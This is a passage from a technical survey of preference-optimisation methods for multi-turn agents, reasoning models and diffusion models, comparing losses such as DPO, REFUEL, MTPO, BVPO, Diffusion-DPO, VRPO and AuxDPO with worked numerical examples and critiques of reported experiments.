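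DMPO also did better than DPO in ScienceWorld when the rejected trajectories were longer. DPO's performance dropped quickly, while DMPO's did not. The paper attributes this to length normalisation, but the low weight DMPO gives to late turns could also explain it, because noisy attempts tend to go wrong by repeating themselves. In support of this second explanation, DMPO's best value of γ was lower with noisy data than with clean data. A comparison with discounted DPO could separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

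### REFUEL and the conversations a model actually has

Developers often train on the last turn of stored conversations and treat everything before it as the prompt. Another model usually wrote the assistant's earlier messages. Once deployed, the trained model continues from its own messages, which draw different replies and lead to states that training never covered. Gao and colleagues designed REFUEL to remove this mismatch, known as covariate shift.

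In each round, the current policy π_k talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. From the conversation so far, s, it produces two responses, y and y′, and continues each one to the end. A reward model then scores the two complete conversations, giving R and R′, and training minimises

L = E[(β log(π(y | s)/π_k(y | s)) − β log(π(y′ | s)/π_k(y′ | s)) − (R − R′))²]

Both responses start from s, so that state's partition function cancels. No other state's partition function appears in the loss, because the loss contains no log-ratios for later messages. Restarting mid-interaction is difficult for a robot but easy for a language model, which only needs the partial conversation as input.

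The squared error averages out randomness in the users' replies, leaving the value of a response if the current policy writes all later messages. One round of training therefore improves on the current policy but does not reach the optimum.

In the timetable example, checking and skipping are worth the same if the reference model continues the conversation, so the first round leaves the frequency of checking at 20%. But at β = 1, that round also teaches the policy to name a train 88% of the time after a check and to give general advice 73% of the time without one. Under this improved policy, checking is worth 1.26 points and skipping 0.73, so the second round raises the frequency of checking to 29.8%, already above the 25% that is optimal with a fixed reference model. REFUEL measures each penalty from the previous round's policy, so it doesn't keep the model close to its starting point.

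Gao and colleagues prove a guarantee that allows for random user replies. For conversations of H turns and N rounds of training, at least one of the resulting policies falls short of a comparison policy by at most an amount of order

H/√N + H · √(C_s · C_y · ε)

Here ε is the average squared error of the regression. C_s is the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy and the trained policies reach any state, and C_y is the corresponding ratio for responses. If good conversations pass through states that the model almost never reaches, C_s is very large and the bound is too loose to be informative. The theorem also assumes that training begins with a uniformly random policy, but the experiments began with an instruction-tuned model and ran for two rounds.

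The table shows which turns account for REFUEL's gain. For each turn, it gives the percentage of conversations in which GPT-4 preferred each model to the 8-billion-parameter starting model. DPO here trains on any turn, using stored conversation histories.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 8 billion parameters | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
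| REFUEL, 8 billion parameters | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

DPO's advantage over the starting model disappears as the conversation goes on, while REFUEL's grows slightly, as one would expect if stored histories were the problem. The 70-billion-parameter model is clearly better on average than Gao and colleagues' small model. They emphasise that the small model beats it in long conversations, but with 500 conversations, the small model's leads of 4.2 points at turn 4 and 3.2 points at turn 5 are within the range of chance.

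In a second test, the user's questions came from existing datasets and did not depend on the assistant's replies. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, against 80.2% for the best alternative, and 79.6% against 73.4% on UltraInteract. These leads may come from training on the model's own histories, and on every turn instead of only the last. Better handling of user reactions can't explain them here.

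REFUEL therefore does not require a Bradley-Terry model or deterministic transitions. But it does require a simulated user that behaves like real users, and a reward model whose score differences are meaningful in size, because the loss uses those differences directly.

### Conversations as a contest

Training can also use comparisons of whole conversations without assigning any scores. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that there is some probability of preferring one complete conversation to another with the same opening prompt. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. When both players use this policy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by switching to a different one.

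Such a policy exists even when preferences are cyclic. In the earlier cycle of question, advice and sympathy, any policy that always gives the same response loses to another policy. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time.

Lang and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player, which makes the equilibrium unique. Their algorithm, MTPO, defines an action's value as the probability that the conversation it leads to beats a complete conversation by the opponent, minus future penalties. The opponent starts from the beginning, not from the current state, so a good reply in a conversation that began badly still gets a low value. Each update moves the policy according to

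π_new(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s)^(βρ) · π_old(a | s)^(1−βρ) · exp(ρ · Q(s, a))

where ρ is the step size and Q is the value just described, computed with the current policy on both sides. With exact updates on a finite set of states, the divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after k rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The version for language models estimates the values with a separate network.

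Q averages over the environment's replies, so random transitions cause no error relative to this target, but the target is a win rate rather than an average reward. In the railway example, outcome-based raters prefer the seat request only 41.5% of the time, so without a penalty the equilibrium policy always sends the refund form, even though the request is worth twice as much on average. With β = 0.1, the policy makes the request 30% of the time. As with IPO, using win probabilities discards information about how large a success or failure is.

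A policy that usually wins but occasionally does something disastrous can have the same win rate as one that never does. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, raise this objection to MTPO and similar methods, and replace the average with measures that give bad outcomes more weight. Their framework covers only single responses.

#### The teacher and the car dealer

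Lang and colleagues built an environment in which one model plays a teacher and another plays a student with preferences, such as liking class discussions and disliking lectures. Google's Gemini Ultra generated the original conversations and judged which of two conversations showed better teaching. The trained teachers were T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

With Gemini Ultra as the judge, the better of two MTPO variants beat a model trained on single-turn judgements in 72% of comparisons at the smaller model size and more than 93% at the larger one. It also beat multi-turn RLHF, which fits a Bradley-Terry reward to the same conversation-level preferences, in 71% and 86% of comparisons. In a related test with a smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL, its win rate against multi-turn RLHF was only 59%, so the size of the advantage evidently depends on the judge. No humans took part as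 students or raters.

The second environment has a true score, the price at which a car dealer sells a car. Ordinary reinforcement learning on that score averaged 58.4, while MTPO averaged 57.1 when trained only on preferences generated from the score. When multi-turn RLHF and MTPO both learned from a fixed set of preferences, RLHF averaged 53.2 and MTPO 58.6. The preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so cyclic judgements can't explain why RLHF did worse. RLHF's reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, whereas MTPO keeps comparing the policy's conversations with one another.

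#### Judging every turn

Lang and colleagues argue for judging only complete conversations, because a chatbot that asks for more details may look unhelpful until the rater sees the better answer that follows. Wu and colleagues instead call for a preference at every turn, because this identifies which step was wrong. They model the conversation as a two-player Markov game, in which both players move through states and each receives a payoff at every turn. A player's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its conversation so far to the opponent's.

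Each comparison covers the conversation from the beginning, so a poor first message can lose points at every later turn. Early actions therefore count more than later ones, as in DMPO. Wu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, arguing that people master simple early tasks before complex later ones. However, a first message whose benefit appears only later in the conversation loses the early comparisons.

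Their first algorithm, MPO, trains the policy so that β times its log-ratio to the previous policy equals Q minus β log Z. MPO can't calculate Z, so it replaces β log Z with half the number of remaining turns, which is what Q would be if every remaining comparison were a tie. This equals the average of Q when the current policy competes with itself from the same state, but β log Z is a soft maximum, which is higher than the average. The error is small only if β is large relative to the differences in Q. For example, if two responses are equally likely on the last turn and one always beats the other, their Q values are 0.75 and 0.25, and the substitute is 0.5. The true value of β log Z is 0.53 at β = 1 and 0.68 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, matching the target with the substitute would require making the better response 12 times as likely, which is impossible because it starts at 50%.

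Their second algorithm, OMPO, optimises visit frequencies subject to the flow constraint that DMPO omits. Each update also predicts the opponent's next move by extrapolating from the last two. OMPO needs a number of updates proportional to 1/ε to come within ε of the equilibrium, compared with 1/ε² for MPO. In small random grid worlds with exact calculations, OMPO achieved in about 100 updates what took MPO 2,000.

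For language models, Wu and colleagues simplify both algorithms by estimating Q from the current turn alone, after finding that rolling out the whole conversation made little difference by the third round. In this form, the methods treat each turn as if the conversation ended there, so the experiments don't test the planning that motivated the Markov game.

They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds with a small preference model as judge. GPT-4o mini then rated Mistral's answers on MT-Bench-101, a set of multi-turn dialogues, on a scale from 1 to 10. The starting model scored 6.22. The best rounds of MPO and OMPO scored 6.74 and 6.78, compared with 6.55 for step-wise DPO. DPO on whole conversations reached 6.36 but fell to 5.39 by its third round. On mathematics problems, OMPO raised Qwen2-7B's average accuracy from 70.5% to 72.8%. Step-wise DPO reached 72.6%, but it needed GPT-4 to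 find the first wrong step in each solution.

### Recent variants for unequal trajectories

Work from 2026 has focused on selecting and weighting steps. In *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) train agents that operate phone apps for two kinds of user. One wants tasks done quickly, and the other wants the agent to refuse optional permissions, switch off tracking and log out afterwards, which adds steps to the task.

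The method, TIPO, aligns the two trajectories step by step and fills the gaps with a "no action" placeholder. It applies a DPO loss to each pair of aligned steps, with the difference in implicit rewards multiplied by a weight α. The weight comes from rules that score how strongly each action reflects the user's attitude to privacy. A gate sets the difference to zero if the preferred side contains only a placeholder.

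The gate lets the model learn to favour an extra protective step over doing nothing when the preferred trajectory has that step. But when the rejected trajectory has it, the preferred side is a placeholder, and the model gets no signal at that position to leave the step out. The weight α is inside the logistic function, where it acts like a separate β for each step. A low weight slows learning at first but doesn't reduce the gap eventually needed for a low loss.

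The alignment itself poses a more basic difficulty, because the loss evaluates both actions in one shared context, even though the agent took them in different states once the trajectories separated. The partition function cancels in the formula only because the loss uses this shared context, so the cancellation is not valid when the states differ.

Lin and colleagues collected 151 tasks with two trajectories each, about 27 steps per trajectory. Their measure of compliance with the user's privacy preference rose from 31.94 with DPO to 38.93 with the weights added, and to 46.22 with both the weights and the gate. The share of cases in which the agent distinguished the two users rose from 59.26% to 62.96% and then to 66.67%. These percentages match 16, 17 and 18 cases out of 27, so each component may have improved only one case.

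In *When and What to Teach*, a web agent with 3 billion parameters learns from its failures while in use. When the agent (the student) fails at a task and GPT-4o (the teacher) succeeds at it, the two attempts form a preference pair. The method keeps only the teacher's turns that the student is least likely to produce and the student's turns that it is most likely to repeat, and it averages the log-probabilities over these turns. Dropping turns creates a problem beyond the one from averaging, because it removes terms that the telescoping sum needs.

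On a sequence of 125 browser tasks, the untrained student completed 30. DPO on full trajectories raised this to 37.5 on average across runs, and DPO with selected turns and fewer teacher calls raised it to 40.5 with about half the computation. SimPO did best on full trajectories, with 44.5, and fell to 40.5 with the same selection. Departing from the derivation saved computation for both objectives but improved success only for DPO.

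### What agent developers use now

Published recipes for multi-turn agents, such as those for the open models described at the start, mostly rely on reinforcement learning. Thomson adds a DPO stage before reinforcement learning, using preference pairs taken from the middle of a task.

Pairs of this kind resemble REFUEL's data, since both options start from the same state. But they usually record only which option won, so chance can still affect the label. REFUEL and reinforcement learning avoid this bias, but both require an environment where the agent can practise, and a developer who has built one has less reason to use a loss on stored pairs instead.

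The table compares the assumptions of these methods, with DPO on whole trajectories as the baseline.

| Method | What training optimises | Data needed | Assumption dropped | Assumption added or kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on whole trajectories | Total reward minus a KL penalty at each step | Pairs with the same starting state | One action per prompt | Logistic choices; deterministic transitions, or raters who judge decisions |
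| DMPO | Average reward per turn minus a penalty on visit frequencies | Pairs with the same starting state | Equal penalty and weight at every turn | Judges compare averages; exact only for equal lengths and deterministic transitions |
| REFUEL | Final score minus a penalty for leaving the previous policy | Two scored continuations from each sampled point | Logistic choices; deterministic transitions; stored histories | Meaningful scores; realistic simulated users |
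| MTPO | Probability of winning against another conversation, minus a KL penalty | New conversations and a preference model | A common score; deterministic transitions | Only the win rate matters; accurate value estimates |
| MPO and OMPO | Sum of win probabilities over all turns | Comparisons at every turn | A common score; deterministic transitions | Judges can assess unfinished conversations; a constant can replace log Z |
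| TIPO | Weighted preferences between aligned steps | Paired trajectories with scored steps | Equal weight for every step | Aligned steps are real alternatives |
| DPO averaged over selected turns | Difference in average log-ratios | A failed attempt and a teacher's success | Use of the complete trajectory | Omitted turns and differences in length do not matter |

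## Models whose output depends on hidden random steps

The losses for conversations assume that raters can read everything the model wrote. With a reasoning model or an image generator, raters usually see only the final output y, not the hidden steps z, such as a reasoning trace or a series of unfinished images. The model draws these steps itself, so there is no luck term. But the loss depends on the total probability of y across every possible z, which developers can't compute for long traces.

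### Two traces that lead to the same answer

Suppose the model can generate two reasoning traces about the traveller's cancelled train, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model. Trace 1 includes the fact that the ticket seller is unknown, and the model then outputs a question to the traveller about who sold the ticket with probability 0.9. Trace 2 leaves this fact out, and the probability of the question is 0.1. In both cases, the model otherwise outputs the advice. The total probability of the question is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

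Training now changes the probabilities of the traces to 0.8 and 0.2 and changes nothing else. The question's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so its log-ratio is log(0.74/0.5) = 0.392. A developer who has recorded only one trace per response can't calculate this value. The joint log-ratio of trace and question is log 1.6 = 0.470 for trace 1 and log 0.4 = −0.916 for trace 2. The second value has the wrong sign, since the question became more likely.

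The reference model had used trace 1 in 90% of the cases where it asked the question. Averaging the ratios 1.6 and 0.4 with weights 0.9 and 0.1 gives 1.48, which equals 0.74/0.5. Averaging their logarithms with the same weights gives 0.331, but the loss needs log 1.48, which is about 0.392. A sampled trace therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the ratio but a biased estimate of the log-ratio. The standard deviation of the log-ratio estimate is 0.42, which is larger than the log-ratio itself.

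### Why a loss on traces can still be correct

We can also treat the trace and the answer as one long response. The raters ignore the trace, so r(x, y) is the same for every z, and the one-step derivation gives

π*(z, y | x) = π_ref(z, y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Summing both sides over z gives the usual formula for π*(y | x), with the same Z(x), so the loss on traces and answers together has the right optimum for the answers. At that optimum, the implicit reward of (z, y) is r(x, y) − β log Z(x) for every trace z, so it doesn't depend on which trace the developer recorded.

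However, reaching this optimum requires more of the policy. Suppose raters prefer the question to the advice 74% of the time and β is 1.

| Policy | Probability of trace 1 | Question after trace 1 | Question after trace 2 | Question overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Only the traces change | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.740 |
| Optimum of the loss on traces and answers | 0.692 | 0.962 | 0.240 | 0.740 |

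Both of the last two policies minimize a loss on the answers alone, but only the last one minimizes the loss on traces and answers. If the model could change the probabilities of its traces but not of its answers after each trace, this loss would be lowest when trace 1 had probability 0.734. The question would then have probability 0.687, although the model could have reached 0.74.

The additional requirement comes from the KL penalty. *A Diffusion Model Framework for Unsupervised Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), whose title hides a useful appendix, *A Diffusion Model Framework for Unsupervised Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, derives the chain rule behind it:

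KL(traces and answers) = KL(answers) + average KL(traces, given the answer)

In the example, the policy that changes only the traces has a KL divergence of 0.120 on the answers and a further 0.073 on the traces. The second term is zero only if each answer comes with the same mix of traces as in the reference model. The loss therefore preserves the reference model's link between reasoning and answer, even though the raters expressed no view on it.

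### Reasoning models

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, treat the loss on answers alone as correct and the loss on sampled traces as a noisy substitute. The gradient of log π(y | x) equals the average gradient of log π(z, y | x) over traces z drawn from the current policy given x and y. At the start of training, the current policy is the reference model that produced the recorded traces, so the substitute's gradient is correct on average. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the recorded traces stop being representative, and the gradient becomes biased as well as noisy.

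Bias-Variance Optimized Preference Optimization (BVPO) adds a second DPO loss on responses the model generates from an empty trace, which switches reasoning off. This loss has no noise from sampled traces, but it ignores the reasoning process. BVPO weights the trace loss by α and the empty-trace loss by 1 − α, then sums them.

The theoretical result is weaker than it first seems. Setting α = 0.5 cuts the variance due to traces to a quarter, but halving the gradient would do the same. Zhu, Chen and colleagues also derive the α that minimizes mean squared error, and the resulting error is never higher than with either loss alone. Calculating this α requires the gradient of the loss on answers, which is intractable, and the experiments all use α = 0.5.

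The experiments tested three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote five responses per UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model scored only the final answers. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. The table gives win rates in percent with reasoning on, which GPT-4o judged. The second column shows how many times larger the variance of a response's log-probability was with reasoning than without.

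| Model | Variance ratio | Arena-Hard: before, DPO, BVPO | AlpacaEval 2: before, DPO, BVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 10.17 | 16.3, 19.1, 24.2 | 15.7, 18.3, 26.1 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 3.68 | 4.4, 5.1, 8.7 | 5.4, 6.4, 8.6 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 1.23 | 65.4, 68.7, 71.5 | 48.7, 48.9, 50.6 |

BVPO's lead over DPO is largest where reasoning adds the most variance and smallest where it adds the least, which fits the explanation. But this pattern comes from only three models, and the variance was measured in log-probabilities, not gradients. BVPO also trains on a second set of pairs, and Zhu, Chen and colleagues report no run with the empty-trace loss alone, so some of the gain may come from the additional data.

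Training on general conversations did not harm mathematical reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score across six benchmarks rose from 44.7 to 47.8 with DPO and 48.7 with BVPO. The two larger models gained 1.8 and 1.4 points with BVPO.

### A lower bound in place of the likelihood

In a diffusion model with T steps, the hidden steps z are the unfinished versions of the image, from the noisiest, z_T, to the clearest, z_1. Preference datasets usually contain only finished images, so developers have no record of the steps that produced them. They can fill in the missing steps using the noising process q, a known, fixed procedure that turns any image into noise.

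For any hidden path z, π(y) equals π(z, y) / π(z | y), leaving out the prompt. Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting log q(z), and averaging over paths drawn from q gives

log π(y) = E_q[log π(z, y) − log q(z)] + KL(q(z) ‖ π(z | y))

The last term is never negative, so the first term is a lower bound on the log-probability, known as the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The bound is exact when q equals the model's own distribution over paths given y. *Generative Models* (2026) notes that choosing q well tightens the bound, but that diffusion models keep q fixed.

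DPO needs the difference between two log-probabilities, one under the policy and one under the reference model. Subtracting their bounds gives

ELBO_θ − ELBO_ref = log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)) − [KL(q ‖ π_θ(z | y)) − KL(q ‖ π_ref(z | y))]

The term in brackets can be positive or negative, so the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound. In the two-trace example, the log q terms cancel and the difference becomes the average joint log-ratio under q, which can be far from the true log-ratio of 0.392.

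| Traces drawn from q | Difference between the bounds |
|---|---|
| Always trace 1 | 0.470 |
| Trace 1 in 90% of cases | 0.331 |
| Each trace half the time | −0.223 |

### Diffusion-DPO

The standard method, Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2023), draws denoising paths from the noising process because they cannot be sampled efficiently from the current model. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) sets out the derivation, which starts from a DPO loss on whole denoising paths. In that loss, the log-ratio of an image is an average over the paths by which the current model could have produced it.

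The log-ratio of a path is a sum over T steps, and evaluating all of them for every image would take a lot of compute. Because −log σ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of the single-step losses is at least as large as the loss of the average gap between the two images. For example, if the gap is 3 at one noise level and −1 at another, the loss of the average gap is 0.313 and the average loss is 0.681. Training can therefore minimize the average loss as an upper bound, using one random step at a time. For a given average gap, this bound is lowest when the gap is the same at every noise level, which the original objective doesn't require.

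*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) describes the result as an upper bound on the original loss. The bound holds for the loss after the noising process replaces the model's own paths, but not for the exact DPO loss, because this replacement can raise or lower the log-ratio.

Each denoising step is a Gaussian distribution, so its log-probability reduces to a squared error. Let ε be the noise added to an image, and ε_θ and ε_ref the noise that the policy and the reference model predict from the noisy version. In the form that *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses, the loss is

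L = −E[log σ(−βT ω_t · (D_w − D_l))]

D = ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(z_t, t)‖²

where ω_t is a weight for the noise level and D_w and D_l are the values of D for the preferred and rejected images. The policy lowers the loss by becoming better than the reference model at removing noise from preferred images, or worse at removing it from rejected ones.

According to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a variant called D3PO avoids the substitution by taking the noisy versions from the model's own denoising process. This corresponds to keeping a reasoning model's recorded trace, and it means D3PO cannot use datasets that contain only finished images.

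### A video method with a partition function for every frame

*Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a video as a series of decisions. The state is the prompt and the frames so far, and the action is the next frame. As in any multi-step interaction, each state has its own partition function.

The telescoping sum would cancel these terms if the values were those of the optimal policy. Cheng and colleagues instead use the values that apply when the reference model produces all later frames. Subtracting the average action value under the reference model then removes log Z at each state, but leaves a KL divergence:

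Q^ref(s, a) − V^ref(s) = β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) + β · KL(π_ref(· | s) ‖ π*(· | s))

In the timetable example, checking and then naming a train has a summed log-ratio of 0.566 and a summed divergence of 0.434. These add up to 1, which is the total reward of 1.5 minus the reference model's expected reward of 0.5. The method therefore handles the partition functions correctly, but like the first round of REFUEL, it leaves the model checking 20% of the time.

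The experiments don't test this derivation. The stated training loss is the difference between the denoising losses of two videos plus a fine-tuning loss, without the KL correction. The theory also treats frames as its steps and omits the hidden denoising steps. Cheng and colleagues paired real videos with versions they had reversed, shuffled or blurred, so no one had to compare generated videos. Thirty people rated the results on a scale from 1 to 5. Motion quality rose from 2.32 for the original two-billion-parameter CogVideoX model to 2.92 with fine-tuning and 3.93 with their method. Visual quality fell from 3.12 to 2.98 with fine-tuning but rose to 3.51 with their method. Without a comparison with ordinary Diffusion-DPO, it's unclear from these ratings whether the gain comes from the loss or from the edited videos.

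### Diffusion language models

Some language models also generate by diffusion. They start from a fully masked response and fill in its tokens over several steps, often many at a time. To estimate the ELBO of a finished response, developers mask a random share of its tokens and measure how well the model predicts them. The ELBO is an average over all shares and all choices of tokens, so an estimate from any practical number of samples is noisy.

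Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, show that this noise also biases the loss, because the estimate passes through log σ. Suppose the correct gap is 1, and the noise adds or subtracts one standard deviation with equal probability. With their measured variance of 44.0 for a single masked sample, the loss would be lowest at an average gap of about 6.5. With eight samples the variance is 1.0, and the lowest point is at 1.24. (This assumes that the noise stays the same during training.)

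Variance-Reduced Preference Optimization (VRPO) uses eight samples per bound, draws a new masking ratio for each, and applies the same masks to the policy and the reference model. Using the same masks lets much of the noise cancel when one model's bound is subtracted from the other's. Eight samples require about eight times the computation of one, but the whole stage took less than 0.5% of the computation used for pretraining.

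They trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA on 350,000 pairs. The table shows scores before this training and for several versions of it.

| Samples per bound | Shared masks | Variance of the gap | GSM8K | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 78.6 | 62.2 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 4 | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| 8 | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 66.2 | 14.3 |
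| 4 | No | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |

More samples helped on all three tests. The last row is harder to explain, because a variance of more than 2,000 did little damage and accompanied the best Arena-Hard score. Zhu, Wang and colleagues suspect that separate masks expose the model to more varied data. The variance of the gradient may also matter more than the variance of the gap. The gradient's variance was 10.6 without shared masks, 13.0 with a single sample, and 2.5 with four samples and shared masks. Noise in the reference model's bound affects the gradient only through the pair's weight, which always lies between 0 and 1.

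Work on larger models doesn't always follow this advice. *LLaDA2.0* (2025), which describes diffusion language models with up to 100 billion parameters, estimates each bound in its DPO stage from a single sample. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO to single rated responses, where the baseline for each prompt is a second intractable quantity. It replaces this baseline with one average per batch, the same simplification that reduced accuracy in Richemond and colleagues' experiments.

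Reducing the variance doesn't close the gap between the bound and the true log-probability. Zhu, Wang and colleagues call this gap negligible for a well-trained model, citing earlier work. Preference training can widen it, though, because the loss falls when the bound for a rejected response falls, whether or not the response becomes less likely. Suppose training changed the question's probability from 0.9 to 0.999 after one trace and from 0.1 to 0.001 after the other, with each trace still drawn half the time. The question would still have a probability of 0.5, but the bound with an even q would drop from −1.20 to −3.45.

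*SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad et al., 2025) addresses this problem in reinforcement learning. It raises a lower bound on the probability of responses with above-average rewards and reduces an upper bound on the probability of the others. The upper bound is hard to estimate from a few samples, so in practice the method mixes it with the lower bound. The paper reports accuracy gains over earlier reinforcement learning methods for diffusion language models of 3.6% on GSM8K and 27.0% on Sudoku puzzles. A guaranteed upper bound on the DPO loss would similarly need a lower bound on the policy's probability of the preferred response and an upper bound on its probability of the rejected one, with the two bounds swapped for the reference model.

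## Whether the trained model matches the intended preferences

DPO can produce a model that favours the wrong response even when raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the language model gives one visible response to each prompt, and comparisons are unlimited. This can happen because a real language model can't represent every possible policy. Real datasets also cover only a few of the possible responses, and even the exact optimum of the penalised objective may rank responses differently from the raters.

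### When the model cannot express the true scores

The derivation assumes that the policy class contains π*. A language model has billions of parameters but assigns probabilities to vastly more responses, so it can't set each probability separately. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in that case. Every setting of the parameters θ implies a set of implicit rewards. With unlimited data, DPO chooses the setting that minimises

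Σ n(y, y′) · KL(p*(y preferred to y′) ‖ p_θ(y preferred to y′))

where n(y, y′) is the number of comparisons between two responses, p* is the raters' probability of preferring the first, and p_θ is the probability that the implicit rewards predict. Geometrically, this is a projection of the true scores onto the nearest scores that the model can express. If the model can express the true scores, the sum is zero and the numbers n don't matter. Otherwise some predictions must be wrong, and DPO tolerates the largest errors on the pairs that raters seldom compared.

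Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose true scores are 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the policy has a single parameter:

π_θ = (e^θ, e^−θ, 1) / (e^θ + e^−θ + 1)

Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, by the same factor relative to response 3. The implicit rewards of responses 1 and 2 relative to response 3 are therefore βθ and −βθ. The true differences are 1 and 2, so no value of θ fits both. If almost all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO fits that difference and sets θ = 1/β. Response 2, the best, then has an implicit reward one point below that of response 3, the worst.

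The table shows the result at β = 1 for different shares of comparisons between responses 1 and 3, with the rest divided equally between the other two pairs.

| Share of comparisons between 1 and 3 | θ | Policy | Average reward | Average reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all | 1.00 | (0.665, 0.090, 0.245) | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| 90% | 0.60 | (0.541, 0.162, 0.296) | 1.87 | 1.76 |
| About 65% | 0 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
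| One third | −0.43 | (0.205, 0.481, 0.314) | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| Best policy in the class | −0.995 | (0.091, 0.664, 0.245) | 2.42 | 2.15 |

In the first two rows, training lowers the average reward below the reference model's 2.00 and makes the second-best response the most probable. The best response loses probability while a worse one gains it, whereas likelihood displacement can reduce the probabilities of both responses in a pair. More data or a better optimiser wouldn't help, because the table is already based on unlimited comparisons and exact minimisation.

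### AuxDPO

Two-stage RLHF avoids this error if its reward model can represent the true scores. The reward model learns the scores 2, 3 and 1 (up to a shared constant) from any mixture with enough comparisons to link all three responses, and RLHF optimizes θ only after that. Gopalan and colleagues designed AuxDPO to reach the same policy without a separate reward model.

They start from the observation that a limited policy can't make use of every detail of the scores. When β is large and the policy stays near the reference model, adding a vector δ to the scores leaves the best θ unchanged if

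E[δ(x, y) · ∇log π_ref(y | x)] = 0, with y drawn from π_ref

AuxDPO therefore gives each response in the dataset an adjustable number δ, which absorbs the part of the scores that the policy can't express. The loss is

L = −E[log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l + δ_w − δ_l)] + λ · ‖average of δ · ∇log π_ref‖²

where r̂_w and r̂_l are the usual implicit rewards and λ sets how strictly training enforces the condition on δ.

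In the example, the gradient of log π_ref is (1, −1, 0), so the condition requires responses 1 and 2 to have the same δ. Call this shared bonus c, measured relative to response 3. The loss is lowest when βθ + c = 1 and −βθ + c = 2, which gives c = 1.5 and βθ = −0.5. These values fit all three pairs exactly, so how often raters compared each pair no longer affects the result. At β = 1, the policy's average reward is 2.20, which is higher than the reference model's but below the 2.42 that the class allows, because the calculation assumes a large β. At β = 10, AuxDPO's θ of −0.050 is close to the best value, −0.053.

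In the theory, there are more responses than parameters, so many vectors δ satisfy the condition. With language models, however, the training set has far fewer responses than the model has parameters, and the gradients of different responses are usually linearly independent. Only δ = 0 then satisfies the condition exactly, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. Any benefit must come from enforcing the condition loosely, so the choice of λ matters more than the derivation suggests.

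Gopalan and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and measured how often each gave the better response in a pair a higher probability than the worse one. The pairs came from RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions for which they paired the correct answer with a wrong one. The table shows the change in this accuracy relative to the untrained model, in percent.

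| Model | MMLU-Pro, DPO | MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO | RewardBench 2, DPO | RewardBench 2, AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.3 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.3 | 22.2 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in every comparison, although IPO scored slightly higher than AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro with the 1-billion-parameter model, at 14.6. When Llama-3.1-8B generated the answers itself, it got 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions right before training, 27.1% after DPO, 32.6% after DPOP and 39.3% after AuxDPO. These gains don't prove that a limited policy class was the problem, because AuxDPO's adjustable numbers could also help by compensating for mislabelled pairs, which UltraFeedback probably contains.

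### When two-stage RLHF wins and when DPO wins

A reward model can also be too limited. Shi and colleagues compare the two methods assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measure each by the penalised objective computed with the true score.

| | Reward model can represent the true score | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains π* | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
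| Policy class does not contain π* | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

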